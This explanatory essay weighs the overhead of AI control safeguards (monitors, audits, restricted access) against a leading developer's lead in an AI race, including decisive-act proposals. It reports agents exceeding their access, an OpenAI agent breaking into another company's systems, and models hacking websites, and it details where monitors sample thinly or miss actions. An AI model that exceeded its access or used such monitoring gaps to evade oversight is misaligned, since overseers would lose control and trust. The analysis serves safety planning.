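# The Cost of AI Control for a Leading Developer in a Race

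## What are control overhead, a lead and a decisive action?

AI control is an approach to using AI models safely when nobody can be sure what goals they have. A developer monitors what a model does, audits its work and limits what it can access. These safeguards are meant to prevent catastrophe even if the model has goals its developer did not intend. Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research coined the term in December 2023. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both running such safeguards on their internal AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions.

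Control overhead is the time, computing power, staff and usefulness that a developer gives up to use AI control. A developer with no competitors could treat this as an ordinary business expense, but the leading developers have competitors, which makes the overhead a matter of dispute. A leader's safeguards use up some of its lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability, and rivals close behind may force the leader to drop those safeguards.

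### Why developers run agents they cannot fully trust

They do it because the agents make them faster. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how Anthropic does its research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the company's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, most of which METR attributed to AI. Staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but those ratings came from informal polls and interviews, and a twelvefold gain in individual productivity does not make the company's overall progress 12 times as fast. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish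 agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

So a developer that kept agents out of its research would avoid much of the danger but, on METR's figures, lose a good part of its recent speed. Anything that slows the agents down also reduces that speed.

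The danger comes from the way developers make models, according to *AI Control*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A model's behavior comes from patterns learned in training, which experts cannot fully interpret, rather than from instructions written line by line. Developers then adjust the model to encourage good outputs and discourage bad ones. This may remove a dangerous tendency, but it may also only make it appear less often or teach the model to hide it. Outsiders can also plant unwanted behavior by corrupting the training data. Researchers have demonstrated both hiding and planting in experiments with existing models. Inside an AI company, a capable agent with goals of its own could run unauthorized experiments on the company's computers, or tamper with training to give the next model the same goals.

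The evidence is mixed on how close these risks are. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarized an investigation of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents there plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent pursued a test so far beyond its developer's intentions that it broke into another company's systems. Outside experts attributed this to overzealous pursuit of the task and thin monitoring, not malice. But *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account of an April 2026 conference, records a near-consensus among the main speakers that most of the risk still lies ahead. By that time, OpenAI's monitoring had caught various kinds of misbehavior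 but no scheming, meaning no model covertly working toward its own goals.

### Alignment and control

Alignment is the attempt to build a model that has the right goals. In AI control, developers assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe if it tried, whatever its goals are. CSET compares testing a model before use to running a background check on a new employee. The check is useful, but an employer still needs other safeguards, such as locking the safe.

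The main attraction of control is that a developer can test it. The developer can investigate whether a model is capable of defeating a given defense by having people or other models attack that defense as hard as they can. It is very hard to establish whether a well-behaved model is sincere, because a model hiding its goals would look the same.

The main weakness of AI control is that its safety depends on what the model is unable to do, so it stops working at some level of capability. CSET warns that developers may find it difficult to tell when they have reached that level. AI control is therefore best understood as a way to get useful work out of untrusted models for a limited time. During that time, somebody has to solve alignment or remove the need to hurry.

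### What the safeguards consume

Most safeguards belong to one of three families, and each draws on a different resource.

In monitoring, a second AI model or a person follows what an agent is doing and flags anything suspicious. A monitoring model uses computing power because it has to read much of what the agent produces, and each flag it raises takes some human attention. Monitoring also slows the work if the agent has to wait. Blocking review, a check that must finish before the model's work may proceed, adds its own duration to the task. A monitor that runs alongside the work causes almost no delay, but it may detect harm only after it has happened.

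Auditing means examining work after the agent has done it. No company has enough skilled people to read everything carefully, so a developer can use sampled audit, which means checking only a chosen fraction of the work. The main constraint is expert hours, because people who can spot a subtle flaw in frontier research code are harder to find than computing power, which a company can buy.

Restricted affordances are limits on the tools, data, networks and permissions a model may use. The idea comes from ordinary computer security, where administrators give each user the least access that the job requires. For example, an agent might be allowed to propose a change to the company's code but not to apply it until a human has reviewed it. Such limits need hardly any computing power, but they make the agent less useful because it cannot do some tasks and has to stop and ask about others.

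This last kind of overhead, friction in other people's work, is easy to underrate because it doesn't show up in a budget. *Ten people on the inside*, an essay about safety work at a careless and hurried AI company, imagines ten worried employees with perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. It predicts that their colleagues will roll back any safeguard that makes other people's work harder. Commenters thought even this was optimistic. One considered 0.3% of the computing power more realistic and argued that almost no useful safeguards leave everyone else's workflow alone. All these numbers are guesses, but the disagreement was mostly about friction, since the same commenter granted that a team could do useful safety work on 0.3%. A single team can absorb the cost of computing power, but friction slows the people whose job is to stay ahead of the competition.

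The distinction between recurring overhead and a one-time delay matters just as much in a race. Anthropic gave examples of both on November 30, 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a one-time delay of at least six weeks. The company also reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and began requiring access-restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These two measures add overhead for as long as they remain in place.

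A six-week delay sets a developer back six weeks, whatever happens afterwards. Safeguards that make all research take 10% longer add about five weeks to a year's worth of work. After 60 weeks' worth of work they have added six weeks, as much as the delay, and the lost time keeps growing as the work continues.

Anthropic's other new measure is a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which the company will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. METR's report listed three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. If models kept arriving at that pace and each one advanced the frontier, the wait would keep the newest model out of capabilities research for very roughly a third of its time as the newest. Older models would continue that research, so the overall loss would be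 less than a third.

Not all of this is control overhead in the strict sense, because part of the six-week delay went to protecting the new model against theft and part to improving its alignment. Control overhead is one part of the safety tax, which is the extra time, money and other resources needed to build or use a safe AI system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. Companies usually don't separate the parts of this tax in their public statements.

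### The lead and the margin

Developers measure a lead in time. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in the November essay that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months. He called six weeks "very substantial" against leads of that size. Break-even overhead is the largest proportional slowdown a leader can bear and still arrive first. It depends on the size of the lead and on how much work remains, because recurring overhead applies to all of that work.

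Any figure for a lead is uncertain because developers keep important facts about their models private. A leader may not know how far ahead it is, or whether it is ahead at all. People also use "lead" to mean either a lead in released products or a lead in capability. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes an October 2026 post in which Amodei said that holding back a model called Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A developer that withholds a product loses customers and revenue but can still use the model in its own research. If it slows its research, it loses capability relative to its rivals, which is the loss that matters for AI control. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which Tech Trenches also quotes, warned investors that safety measures could reduce revenue and "could slow our capability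 gains relative to competitors".

In return for this sacrifice, the leader gets a control margin, which is the amount by which its safeguards exceed the minimum needed to prevent a catastrophe. Nobody can measure this margin directly. The minimum rises as models become more capable, so the margin shrinks even if a developer leaves its safeguards unchanged. Cutting safeguards is tempting because the developer notices the savings immediately but can't see the margin shrinking until it reaches zero.

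*Ten people on the inside* gives an example of what a generous margin might look like. Its most cautious developer aims for less than a 1% chance that its models escape in the first year of use, and less than 5% even if a model tries fairly hard to get around the safeguards. According to the essay, competitive pressure will probably keep developers from holding themselves to any such standard. An opening talk at the April conference offered a similar hypothesis, that the field lacks developers willing to trade capability for safety more than it lacks techniques.

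### The decisive action

If a developer has a short lead and safeguards use up part of it, the developer could try to end the race before the lead is gone. A decisive action is a single step, taken with advanced AI, meant to end the period in which rival AI projects could cause catastrophe. The older name is "pivotal act". *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is meant to exclude actions that are merely helpful, such as curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck with a few aces in it, red for a good superintelligence and black for a disastrous one. Dealing 1% more slowly changes nothing important, while a decisive action stops the deal or turns most of the remaining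 aces red.

The entry's candidates for a decisive action are drastic. A limited AI might prevent anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence. Or it might copy about fifty human researchers into computers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them practically unlimited time to work on alignment while little time passed for everyone else.

Some hope that a leader could do something like this with *controlled* AI. Suppose a careful developer is a few months ahead and expects alignment to take years. If it only waits, a less careful rival will build the dangerous system once the lead runs out. But the leader's untrusted models may already be good enough for one narrow job. If that job ends the race, the safeguards have to hold only until it is finished, and afterwards there is time to solve alignment properly. Arbital describes the goal as finding a decisive action such that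 an AI that does it, and not some other things, is much safer to build. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes confining the AI and giving it only mathematically specified problems, with answers in a form that people can verify without trusting the AI.

That proposal was a reply to the essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which holds that nobody can carry out a decisive action with an unaligned AI. Defenders of this view reason that an AI weak enough to be safe without alignment is too weak to do anything a determined group of people could not do on their own. An Arbital entry gives the extreme case of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, which is perfectly safe but could not end a race. A more realistic example in the same entry is an AI so confined that people can learn from it only whether certain theorems, chosen in advance, have proofs. The entry finds no obvious way to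 save the world with that AI either.

Anyone who hopes to use an untrusted model for a decisive action needs a task whose results people can check and whose completion stops other developers from building dangerous AI. A proof is easy to check, but it is hard to see which proof would halt a rival's data center. A new weapon or molecular technology might halt one, but people would then have to check a design from a model that knows more about the field than they do. The proposal for verified mathematics helps a good deal with checking but, on its own, does very little to stop other developers.

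Other critics would object even if the technical problem were solved. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* opposes having one team forcibly shut down every other advanced AI project, even nonviolently. It argues that the case for this plan is flawed and that adopting the aim damages the institution. Its sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes spreading the change across many people and institutions, which requires more coordination but should involve less extreme risk-taking. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* adds that people mostly don't improve the safety of complex systems through heroic changes. Blunter critics call the idea of a pivotal act a global coup with AI assistance.

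Coordination among rivals may come too late, but the plan has drawbacks even for a strategist who thinks cooperation is hopeless. A rival that suspects the leader of preparing to shut it down has a strong reason to speed up, which would shorten the lead the plan depends on. The leader would also probably have to give its models some of the tools and access that its safeguards had withheld.

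## How long is a leader's lead, and how much overhead can it pay for?

A lead gives a developer time to use before rivals catch up, and for today's leading developers that time is a few months. Freedom Bunker reported that Amodei's November essay put the usual maximum lead at a few months over American rivals and six to 12 months over Chinese ones. Amodei runs one of the leading developers, so he has information that outsiders lack, but he was also arguing for a policy. Outside measurements give similar figures for China but less information about the gap between American companies, which is usually smaller and so limits the leader first.

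### Measured gaps

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of this index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Most other estimates of the gap are near seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* The true gap may be longer, because Epoch dates models by their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months for this, based on the writer's personal estimate, bringing the gap to about nine months.

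More recent data suggest a shorter lead. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged closed models by only four months on average since January 2026. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the Chinese lag in 2026 may have been closer to the bottom of its historical range than to the average. A newcomer with enough computing power can also start from an open-weight model, four months behind the leader.

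### Time, capability and compute

The same comparison of open and closed models shows that a lead in months differs from a lead in capability. The four-month gap was also a gap of 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that rate 8 points should take about seven months rather than four.

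Both numbers can be right. One unusually strong model immediately widens the leader's gap in points, but the gap in months grows only as time passes without a rival catching up. A recent acceleration would have a similar effect, since 8 points in four months is 24 points a year.

The lead is also hard to measure, because developers launch models only every few weeks or months, and a follower's model almost never gets exactly the same score as an earlier frontier model. Comparing it with the next frontier model above understates the gap, while comparing it with the next one below overstates it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through both sets of scores and measure the distance between the lines. An error of a few weeks matters a lot when the whole lead is three months.

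American developers are further ahead in computing power than in model capabilities. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the observed lead is about half that. IFP attributes the difference to copying, which it estimates narrows the gap by about 6.5 months. Anthropic likewise writes in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, but that Chinese developers are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models.

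IFP's numbers also allow a rough estimate of how much lead a developer loses by spending compute on safeguards. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. A developer that gave up half its compute would then lose about three months of lead, and one that gave a tenth of its compute to monitoring would lose about two weeks. This applies a comparison between countries to decisions inside one company, so the exact figures are unreliable. It is safer to conclude that a modest sacrifice of compute shortens the lead less than people might expect, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute. Waiting a month for a reviewer, however, shortens the lead by the full month.

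### What six weeks is worth

METR's time horizons offer a way to convert a lead in months into a lead in capability. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks, with public models reaching up to 27 hours.

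Six weeks is 1.4 months, or 0.38 of a doubling, which multiplies the time horizon by about 1.3. So a developer that made no progress for six weeks, as Anthropic did with one stage of its work, would have a model with a time horizon of 21 hours instead of 27. By the same conversion, a three-month lead multiplies the time horizon by 1.8, a seven-month lead by nearly 4, and a 12-month lead by about 10.

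The doubling time holds up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A change of that size would leave the value of six weeks between 1.27 and 1.34. The check did not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

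Estimates of individual models' horizons are much less certain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or more than 13 months of progress at the current rate. METR has since added harder tasks, which should help, but estimates with errors that large cannot show which of two developers three months apart is ahead.

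Equal multiples of task length are not always equally difficult for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The irregularity lies between 2 and 30 minutes, and today's best models are far past that range. Outside it, equal multiples were close to equally difficult, so the finding is more of a problem for comparisons with 2023 than for estimates of the value of six weeks now.

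A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. The 80% time horizon on OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. If Naam is right, a six-week delay reduces a developer's practical capability by less than a factor of 1.3. Rivals would also lose less by waiting, and the lead in months would stay the same.

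### How well a leader can know its lead

These measurements mostly cover public models, but the race is between internal ones. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration that METR reported becomes clear only when the internal models are included. A rival without access to those models would have underestimated how fast Anthropic was moving, and Anthropic has the same problem with OpenAI and Google.

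Developers have good commercial reasons not to publish evidence of their progress. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes McCandlish's explanation that it could have helped competitors speed up their research. OpenAI, by contrast, published internal measurements of how well its models predict text, including an unreleased model. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. But the measure covers only pretraining, so it misses everything a developer adds afterwards.

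Fear can make a lead seem even smaller to the people deciding how to use it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favored implied that a bigger lead is always better. Qian argues that worries about Chinese talent, data and electricity make the lead feel smaller than benchmarks show, although most of these things matter little to frontier capability over the relevant period. A leader that thinks this way will never feel that it has any lead to spare for safeguards, however large the lead is.

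### The break-even overhead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an earlier essay that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. To express this limit on slowing down as a percentage, we need to know how much work is left.

Suppose the leader needs W more months at full speed to reach its goal, which could be a decisive action or a model capable of taking over the research. Its nearest rival is L months behind, so the rival arrives after W + L months. Safeguards make each month's worth of work take longer by a fraction s, so the leader arrives after W(1 + s) months. The leader stays first if

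W(1 + s) < W + L, which simplifies to s < L/W.

L/W is therefore the break-even overhead. With a three-month lead and 18 months of work remaining, the leader can afford a slowdown of up to 17%. With six months of work remaining it can afford 50%, and with three months, 100%. (A slowdown of 100% means that the work takes twice as long, so the leader is running at half speed.)

| Lead | 18 months of work left | 6 months left | 3 months left |
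|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 17% | 33% |
| 3 months | 17% | 50% | 100% |
| 7 months | 39% | 117% | 233% |
| 12 months | 67% | 200% | 400% |

Which column applies is uncertain, but recent forecasts give some idea. *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research during 2027 at a little under 50%. On the same forecast, it would be surprising if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028. That makes 18 months a reasonable middle figure as of December 2026. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, has warned that an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months, which would make the middle column more realistic.

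Which row applies depends on who counts as a rival. A company that is alone in adopting safeguards has to worry about its nearest American competitor, which is a few months behind. If all the American companies bore the same overhead, none would lose ground to the others, and the lead over China would become the limit. With 18 months of work left, the leader could then slow down by up to 39% without being overtaken, instead of 17%.

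Uncertainty about the lead makes the break-even overhead uncertain too. A leader that believes it is between one and five months ahead, with six months of work left, has a break-even overhead between 17% and 83%. If it is determined to stay first, it has to plan for 17% and will probably give up safeguards it could have kept without falling behind.

A company may also stop accepting overhead well before the break-even point. According to the policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), a developer earns back much of the cost of a frontier model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. So overhead that delays a release costs the leader money even if nobody overtakes it.

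### Spending the lead early or late

In every column of the table's second row, the leader has the same three months to use. The percentage rises from left to right only because there is less work remaining to spread them over, and only if the leader has not already used them. The table is therefore misleading when it suggests that the leader has ample room for overhead in the last months of a race.

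Suppose a leader has a three-month lead and 18 months of work ahead, and it accepts a 17% slowdown from the start. After completing 12 months' worth of work, it has lost two months of its lead. With one month of lead and six months of work left, its break-even overhead is still 17%. If it had run at full speed until then, its break-even overhead would now be 50%, but it would have gone those 12 months without any safeguards that slow the work.

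A one-time delay of D months also uses up lead time, reducing the break-even overhead to (L − D)/W. For a leader three months ahead, a six-week delay lowers it from 17% to 9% with 18 months of work left, or from 50% to 27% with six months left. The delay may still be worthwhile if it fixes a problem that would otherwise require ongoing safeguards.

### Theft and copying

If a rival steals the leader's best model, the lead drops to roughly the time the rival needs to get that model running and build on it. Suppose this takes two weeks and the leader has six months of work left. If the leader could have slowed down by 50% the day before the theft without falling behind, it can now slow down by only about 8%.

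Copying is slower but more common. A follower can train its models on the outputs of the leader's models, buy the same training data more cheaply a few months later, or read about techniques that have already worked. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages, Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. With 18 months of work left, this difference would roughly double the break-even overhead, from under 40% to about 75%. Unlike most safeguards, security therefore offsets at least part of its own overhead, because it preserves the lead that gives the developer time for the others. Anthropic claims to have early evidence that its new defenses have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them.

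But drafting also ties the follower's speed to the leader's, so when the leader slows down, the follower does too. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding back each new model for an extra six months. If copying saves the Chinese developers about six months, the delay deprives them of about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change.

To include this in the formula, let k be the share of the leader's slowdown that the follower also suffers. Each month of delay then shortens the lead by only (1 − k) months, so the break-even overhead becomes L/((1 − k)W). If half the slowdown passes to the follower, a leader with a three-month lead and six months of work left can absorb an overhead of 100% instead of 50%. Nobody has measured k, and it is probably much lower for a strong American rival that does its own research. It also depends on what the follower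 can see, because slower internal research holds a copier back only once it delays the models, products and papers that the copier learns from.

### Plans for leads of different lengths

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, matched safety strategies to the time that political will could provide. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows about ten years of safety work during a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company relies on its own lead of two to nine months and aims for a quick and possibly "janky" handover of the work to AI. Plan D is for a company with very little interest in the problem, where a small internal team gets limited compute, much like the team in *Ten people on the inside*. Plan E assumes the least political will and almost no time.

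The break-even formula matters most in Plan C. With 18 months of work left, a lead of two to nine months can absorb a slowdown of 11% to 50%, so the company has real but limited choices. Under Plan A, cooperation removes most of the race, so the formula mostly stops applying. A company in Plan D may well have a lead, but it won't use much of it for safety, so the team can use only safeguards that demand almost nothing of their colleagues.

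The later AI 2040 roadmap develops Plan C in more detail. It assumes a responsible leader with a lead of one to 12 months, according to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of the plan. Its main recommendation is that the company keep going until its models can automate both AI research and safety work, and then use its lead to pause, because a month of pause produces more safety research when more capable models are speeding it up. This depends on AI control keeping the risk fairly low until then. If control looks likely to fail sooner, there is a case for pausing sooner, although the roadmap would accept some extra risk at the earlier stages to save more of the lead for later.

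Weak security can reverse this advice. If China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods, an early slowdown barely shrinks the leader's lead (k is close to 1). The roadmap suggests that American companies might then move only as fast as China would by default.

The leader also can't use its whole lead on control overhead, because after the company hands the work over to its models, those models need some of the lead to proceed safely themselves. If they need a reserve of R, the break-even overhead falls to (L − R)/W. A leader that is three months ahead, has six months of work left and keeps one month in reserve breaks even at a 33% slowdown instead of 50%.

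The roadmap describes a second limit that does not depend on rivals, so even a developer with a ten-year lead would face it. At some level of capability, safeguards may consume so much that the remaining work is no longer worth the cost.

Even a company that followed Plan C well would be in serious danger. According to the summary, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome, because a few months are not enough to reach a high degree of safety. The summary also considers a company that pauses, lets a rival overtake it, and puts all its resources into safety work that the eventual winner could use. The rival might ignore that work, and chief executives would almost certainly refuse to try this, according to the roadmap.

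## What do monitoring and restricted access cost in compute, staff and speed?

A leader that is three months ahead, with 18 months of work left, can take up to 17% longer before it loses its lead. How close its safeguards bring it to that limit depends on which ones it uses. Automated monitoring might add a fraction of a percent to the computing power that agents use, or it might double it. Restricted access mostly takes up working time, which is harder to measure.

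### The compute bill for monitoring

A monitoring model has to process some share of what the agents read and write. As a fraction of what the agents themselves cost to run, the bill is

monitoring overhead = share of activity read × price of the monitor relative to the monitored model.

The relative price is the cost of running the monitor on a stretch of work, divided by the cost of running the agent to do that work. A developer with several monitors adds up their overheads.

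Suppose a company's agents use $1 million of computing a week, and monitoring their work costs a fifth as much as producing it. Monitoring 25% of the activity then costs 0.25 × 0.2 = 5% of the agents' computing bill, or $50,000 a week. Monitoring all of it costs $200,000 a week, and monitoring 0.2% costs $400.

| Share of activity read | Monitor at 1/20 of the agent's price | At 1/5 | At the same price |
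|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 5% | 25% |
| 100% | 5% | 20% | 100% |

The shares in the table's first column are real figures from Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, a model its staff were using widely. Anthropic had two monitors, both running on the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.6. One read only what the agents wrote, including their reasoning, and covered all such output from the most common agent software. The other also read the instructions and files given to the agents, which made each check longer. Anthropic ran it on 25% of the steps in which those agents took an action, and on 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use.

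A 25% sample covers more than a quarter of the work because each step in a long task includes a record of the earlier steps. By August, roughly half of the text from the common agent software passed through the second monitor at some point, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

The 0.2% sample was much less successful. According to ai.rud.is, all the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating in August happened in that traffic. thezvi adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that during one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that there were three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI.

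In the example above, raising the sample from 0.2% to 25% would raise the overhead on that traffic from 0.04% to 5%. Anthropic was already sampling 25% of some other traffic, so compute alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Staff also have to connect each new kind of traffic to the monitors and deal with the extra alarms.

A developer can also spend compute on a better monitor. Anthropic's second monitor originally gave its verdict immediately, but the company later had it reason in writing first, which takes more compute. In 69 test runs where Mythos Preview had completed a forbidden side task, the detection rate rose from 70% to 93%. The monitor also flagged 1% of ordinary internal traffic instead of 0.3%, leaving over three times as many flags to sort through. On seven real transcripts of reckless or insecure behavior, it caught five instead of six.

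Monitoring that adds 5% to the compute used by agents takes less than 5% of a company's total, because much of the total goes to training. If agents used a fifth of the total (again an illustrative number), the monitors would take 1%. At a little over three months of lead per doubling of compute, that shortens the leader's lead by a day or two. Reading everything with a model that uses as much compute as the agents would take 20% of the company's compute and shorten the lead by about a month.

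### Waiting for a check

Monitors that run alongside the work mainly use compute, but Anthropic acknowledges that they are unsuitable for irreversible actions, such as sending a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) outside the company. For those actions, the check has to finish before the action goes ahead.

OpenAI's monitor, too, reviews actions only after they happen. It covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, according to IT Brief Australia, and lower latency could eventually let OpenAI check actions beforehand.

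The delay from blocking checks is the number of actions multiplied by the time per check. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions during an eight-hour task. If a monitor takes 10 seconds to check each one, the task takes nearly three hours longer, a slowdown of 35%. If all its research slowed down equally, the leader with a three-month lead and 18 months of work would lose its whole lead at about half that slowdown.

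Anthropic avoids most of this delay in Claude Code, its coding agent, with a two-stage check. The first stage answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking (gu-log, 2026). The second stage reasons carefully about only the actions flagged by the first, and it needs little extra compute because it reuses most of the text already processed. Ordinary edits to files under version control skip the check, since people can easily reverse them.

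If, for illustration, the first stage takes half a second and passes 5% of actions to a 10-second second stage, checking 1,000 actions adds about 17 minutes, a slowdown of 3.5% instead of 35%. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says only that the check may have a small effect on cost and delay. By August 2026 the company planned to stop charging customers for the check, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This suggests that the compute cost is modest, although a company might absorb a larger cost to attract customers.

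Wrong decisions by the check also slow the agent down. Backslash Security, a security company relaying Anthropic's figures, reports that the check blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions. That would be about four in a 1,000-action task, and the agent can often find another way to proceed. But the check missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. As of April, Anthropic had not evaluated its blocking checks against the catastrophic scenarios in its risk report. Checks that slow work by a few percent may therefore protect well against accidents without being enough for AI control.

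How much a delay matters also depends on what else the company can do in the meantime. If one of a thousand agents is waiting, the others can continue, but a check that blocks a training run everyone needs holds up the whole company.

### What restricted access takes away

An agent without open network access can't look up documentation, install a software package or call an outside service unless someone has set up an approved route. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolated environments as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. This adds little work for a routine job that always uses the same tools, but more for research, where people often don't know in advance what they will need.

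Narrow permissions also slow work by interrupting developers. Claude Code originally required developers' approval before every potentially risky action. According to The Decoder, this seriously disrupted their work, and many turned off all the checks.

Measurements of the lost time are hard to find. The closest is a customer's account in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Permission requests had slowed the customer's engineers, and work across several code repositories stalled while the agent waited for access to folders. After the company switched to automated checks, this work ran without interruption, and about 10% of sessions included a blocked action. The account is promotional material about a satisfied customer, and the hours lost to checks can't be calculated from how often actions were blocked. It does show that the baseline matters, because an automated check is faster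 than asking a person but slower than having no check.

Limits on access to model weights affect researchers as well as agents. At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, staff devices run only pre-approved software, and people with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. If each login takes 30 seconds, that adds up to four minutes in an eight-hour day, or less than 1%. A colleague's approval could take anywhere from a minute to an afternoon.

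Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, so that a thief would need longer to copy a model and would be easier to catch. The limit slows legitimate transfers too. A two-terabyte model takes less than three minutes to move at 100 gigabits per second, but almost four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. The delay hardly matters if the company moves a model once a month, but it would be a serious nuisance for a team that moves new versions every day.

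Much of this spending would be necessary even if the models were perfectly trustworthy, because the company also has to keep out criminals and competitors. Only the cost of the extra restrictions it needs because of its own models is control overhead. But Anthropic's security program doesn't aim to stop the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders, so a developer that wanted protection against them, or against a model with similar abilities, would have to spend more.

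### Staff and secure clusters

Anthropic's November announcement gives some idea of how many staff a company reassigns when it decides its security isn't good enough. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, most of them from the teams that train its models and keep them running. More than 100 others are to follow, including some senior technical leaders.

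Suppose, for illustration, that the total was 150 people out of a technical staff of 2,000, or 7.5%. Research should slow by less than that, because it also depends on compute and agents, which the company could keep using. But senior people who know how to train frontier models are harder to replace than the average employee. And since some of the 150 went to work on alignment, only part of the loss is control overhead.

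According to Mathur, the company's new restricted clusters are meant to protect its weights and technical secrets, and it plans to move more of its research into similar environments. The restrictions are likely to slow work more as that happens, because every tool, dataset and result that enters or leaves needs an approved route.

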